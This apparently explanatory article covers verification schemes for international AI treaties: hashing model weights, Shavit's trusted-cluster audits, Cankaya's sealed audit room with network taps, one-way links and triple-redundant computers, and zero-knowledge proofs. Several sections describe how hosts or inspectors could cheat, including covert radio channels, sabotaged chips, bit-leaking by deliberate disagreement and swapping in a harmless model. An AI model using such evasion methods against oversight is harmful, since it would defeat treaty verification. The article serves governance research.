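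Besides cables and storage devices, the limit has to cover hidden signals, because a compromised computer can send data by radio or by varying how much power it draws. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, argues that engineers can push such signals below a few kilobits a second much more easily than they can eliminate them. For weights, that may be good enough. At 1 kilobit a second, the 500 GB file would take:

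4,000 billion bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 4 billion seconds, or about 127 years

A training method as short as the Muon formula would still get out in less than a second.

### Proving which file is inside

The usual way for inspectors to tell models apart without taking the weights away is to compare hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to make a second file with the same hash.

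If a host gives inspectors the hash of a model, it cannot later pass off a different model as the same one. The inspectors can keep the hash for years without learning any of the weights.

A hash hides weights better than it hides short secrets. A rival could discover a single training setting by hashing every plausible value and seeing which result matched the host's hash, but could not guess a whole model this way. To protect a short secret, the host has to attach a long random string to it before hashing and keep the string private.

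*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme for inspecting AI training using hashes. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory and record its hash. The developer would keep the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, and give inspectors only the hashes of these records.

Later, the developer would load the records into a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers with no outside connection. The cluster would start from one saved version, repeat a short stretch of training and check that the result roughly matched the next saved version. It could also test the finished model. The inspectors would learn whether the records were genuine and whether the training had followed the rules, without seeing the data or the weights.

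Shavit estimated that this would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes that the world has 10 million fast AI chips and that each inspector checks 1,000 a year. Checking about 232,000 chips a year would give inspectors a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run within a month of its end, if the run used about 10²⁵ calculations, roughly as many as DeepSeek's largest V4 run.

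The scheme relies on chips that report accurately, although Shavit acknowledged that an owner with unlimited physical access could tamper with them. It also needs a cluster that both sides trust. Two rival governments might never agree on one, and much of the later work aims to remove this requirement.

### One inspection, step by step

Cankaya's 2026 proposal replaces the trusted cluster with a sealed audit room at the host's own site. Under a hypothetical treaty, developers would have to put frontier models through an agreed weapons test before releasing them. Inspectors would want to know whether the model a company has been selling for a month passes that test.

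The host first commits to a file by hashing the weights and giving the inspectors the hash. It also has to commit to what its servers have been doing, or it could submit a harmless model for testing and sell a dangerous one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists getting the right model into the test among the main difficulties. To address this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps, devices that copy the signal passing through a cable, on every data cable in and out of the site. The taps would hash all the traffic. The inspectors would receive the hashes, and the host would store the original traffic.

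The inspectors then pick random stretches of the past month's traffic and choose a weapons test. The host has already committed by this point, so it can no longer swap the model or rewrite the record. The inspectors' choices enter the room through a link that carries data only inwards.

Next, the host supplies the weights and the chosen traffic. Computers in the room hash both and compare the results with the hashes the inspectors already hold. If a file is missing or its hash doesn't match, the host fails the inspection.

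The computers now put the customers' original questions to the committed model. If it gives the same answers customers received, it is the model the company has been selling. Reproducing those answers is hard because computers round their results after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. An AI chip may change the order when it handles 16 requests together instead of eight. Cankaya would have the host record such details so that the computers in the room can repeat the calculation exactly.

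After identifying the model, the computers run the weapons test on it and produce a verdict of a few words, perhaps that the file matches and the model passed. They add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so that nobody can alter the verdict afterwards. The host reads a copy of the verdict as it leaves, and the weights stay where they were.

The room can be small because inspectors need only a sample of the traffic. If 1% of a company's traffic broke the rules, the chance that 300 random checks would include at least one violation is:

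1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A large data centre needs the same number of checks as a small one. Cankaya thinks three racks of equipment might be enough, so the room holding them would be much easier to guard than the rest of the building.

Even a one-word verdict can leak a secret, depending on what the inspectors test. Checking whether the training code used the Muon optimizer could reveal a valuable choice in one answer. A thief would need trillions of answers to copy the model itself, since checking whether weight number 5,000,000 is above zero would reveal only one bit of it.

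The host would therefore want to read each test program before it ran. The inspectors might object, because a developer that knew the test could train its model to pass. As a compromise, the two sides could approve a large collection of tests in advance and let the inspectors pick from it at random.

### Equipment that might steal, and equipment that might lie

Whoever supplies the computers in the audit room could tamper with them. Inspectors could hide memory or a transmitter in a machine that handles the weights, and the host could rig its machine to report that the model passed regardless of the test.

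The two sides could inspect each device together, which works for simple parts but probably not for computer chips. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Other researchers have sabotaged a chip without altering its layout, by changing only the traces of impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. Even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

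Trusted execution environments are chip features meant to run only approved code and hide the data from everyone, including the chip's owner. Nvidia already offers a version, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. A Chinese inspector would also have to trust an American manufacturer.

Cankaya would therefore limit joint inspection to parts that do no computing. An optical splitter, which sends the same light signal down two cables, can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together. Either side can examine it under a microscope or demand to take it to a laboratory.

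Another precaution is to keep the inspectors' equipment at the site permanently, as the host of a chemical inspection can keep the parts of an analyser that touched a sample. Keeping those parts cost about $15,000 per inspection. Three AI servers at $300,000 to $400,000 each would cost roughly $1 million per site, which a developer protecting a $5 billion model could easily afford. Keeping the machines stops anyone from carrying off hidden memory, but it does not stop a hidden transmitter from sending data out or make the host's own equipment trustworthy. The host could also take apart a machine the inspectors left behind and learn how to fool the next one, unless both sides guarded or destroyed it.

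One-way links stop data from travelling back through the cables, because the sending end has a laser but no light sensor and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The verdict has to travel outwards, so Cankaya adds a relay that belongs to the host. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself, and it can delay messages so that their timing carries no information. A splitter then returns a copy to the inspectors' machine, which checks that the relay has not altered the message. Radio signals and power lines need separate shielding, filters or jamming.

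None of these measures shows that a computer's results are accurate. To check them, Cankaya proposes putting at least three computer systems in the room: one that the host trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one from a third party. All receive the same files, and no verdict leaves the room unless their outputs match. This would block both a false result from the host's system and an attempt to send out weights through the inspectors' system, because either would make the outputs differ.

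Each side still needs fast AI chips to run the model, and may not trust the company that made them. The proposal would have a much simpler computer supervise the chips. This computer gives the chips a customer's question and compares their answer with the one the host claims the model gave. The chips never receive the host's answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot copy it to fake a match.

This arrangement fails if all three systems share a flaw, so they would need different suppliers and software. A compromised machine could also send a signal by disagreeing on purpose. Suppose the treaty tolerates ten unexplained disagreements a year, and each carries one bit. Ten bits are far too few to steal weights, but a hidden program could disagree only if it found a particular method in the training records, which would tell a rival whether the method was there. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits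 from the room could matter.

The machines' results will sometimes differ even when nobody has cheated, because of a software bug or a cosmic ray. False alarms could destroy the treaty if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, but a cheat would have a ready excuse if they dismissed them all as faults. The two sides would have to test the room at length to learn how often faults cause mismatches, and agree beforehand on how to investigate them.

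Zero-knowledge proofs might one day make the shared room unnecessary. These mathematical proofs let anyone verify the result of a calculation without seeing the private numbers used in it. The host could run the test on its own machines and send out only the result and the proof, so no foreign equipment would come near the weights.

These proof systems are still slow. One that Cankaya describes took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Most of them hide the weights but reveal the model's design, including the number and type of its layers.

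### What exists and what nobody has tried against a state

| Part | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Hashes, optical splitters and ordinary network taps | In commercial use. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to record traffic in Frankfurt |
| Exit limits on weights | In use at Anthropic since 2025, at first in a preliminary form |
| Taps that hash traffic with fixed circuits | Researchers have designed suitable circuits, but Cankaya knew of no product |
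| Exact repetition of a model's answers | A prototype works on a model with 4 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for large models | Demonstrated, but too slow for routine use |
| Sealed audit room with computers from rival states | A design on paper |

The closest precedents for the complete room come from nuclear arms control. Cankaya describes two systems, CIVET and TRIS, that analyse radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only whether it passed, not the measurements. These precedents are encouraging, but analysing detector readings takes far less computation than running a model with a trillion weights, so the equipment can be much simpler.

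Nobody has tested an audit room for AI against a determined intelligence agency, and even a successful test might not show that the room is secure. A state could build a copy, practise on it in secret and wait until it had an attack that worked. Cankaya replies that a spy who wants to stay hidden has to defeat every layer of protection on every attempt, since one failure could expose the operation. That risk would deter a government that wanted the treaty to last, but it would do less to deter one that needed to steal only one model and was ready to abandon the treaty afterwards.

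Estimates of how soon inspections could start vary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes still needs specialised hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the methods based on chips, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress.

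Until then, inspectors would depend more on people. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that human-led audits require some access and trust. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, none of which requires new technology. These methods keep foreign equipment away from the weights, but a researcher answering an inspector's questions could easily reveal a training method.

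*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests another way to start early. It argues that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. That is reasonable for counting chips, since an inspector with only a notebook cannot copy a model. But testing what a model can do would mean letting inspectors and their equipment near the weights before anyone had built a secure room for the tests.
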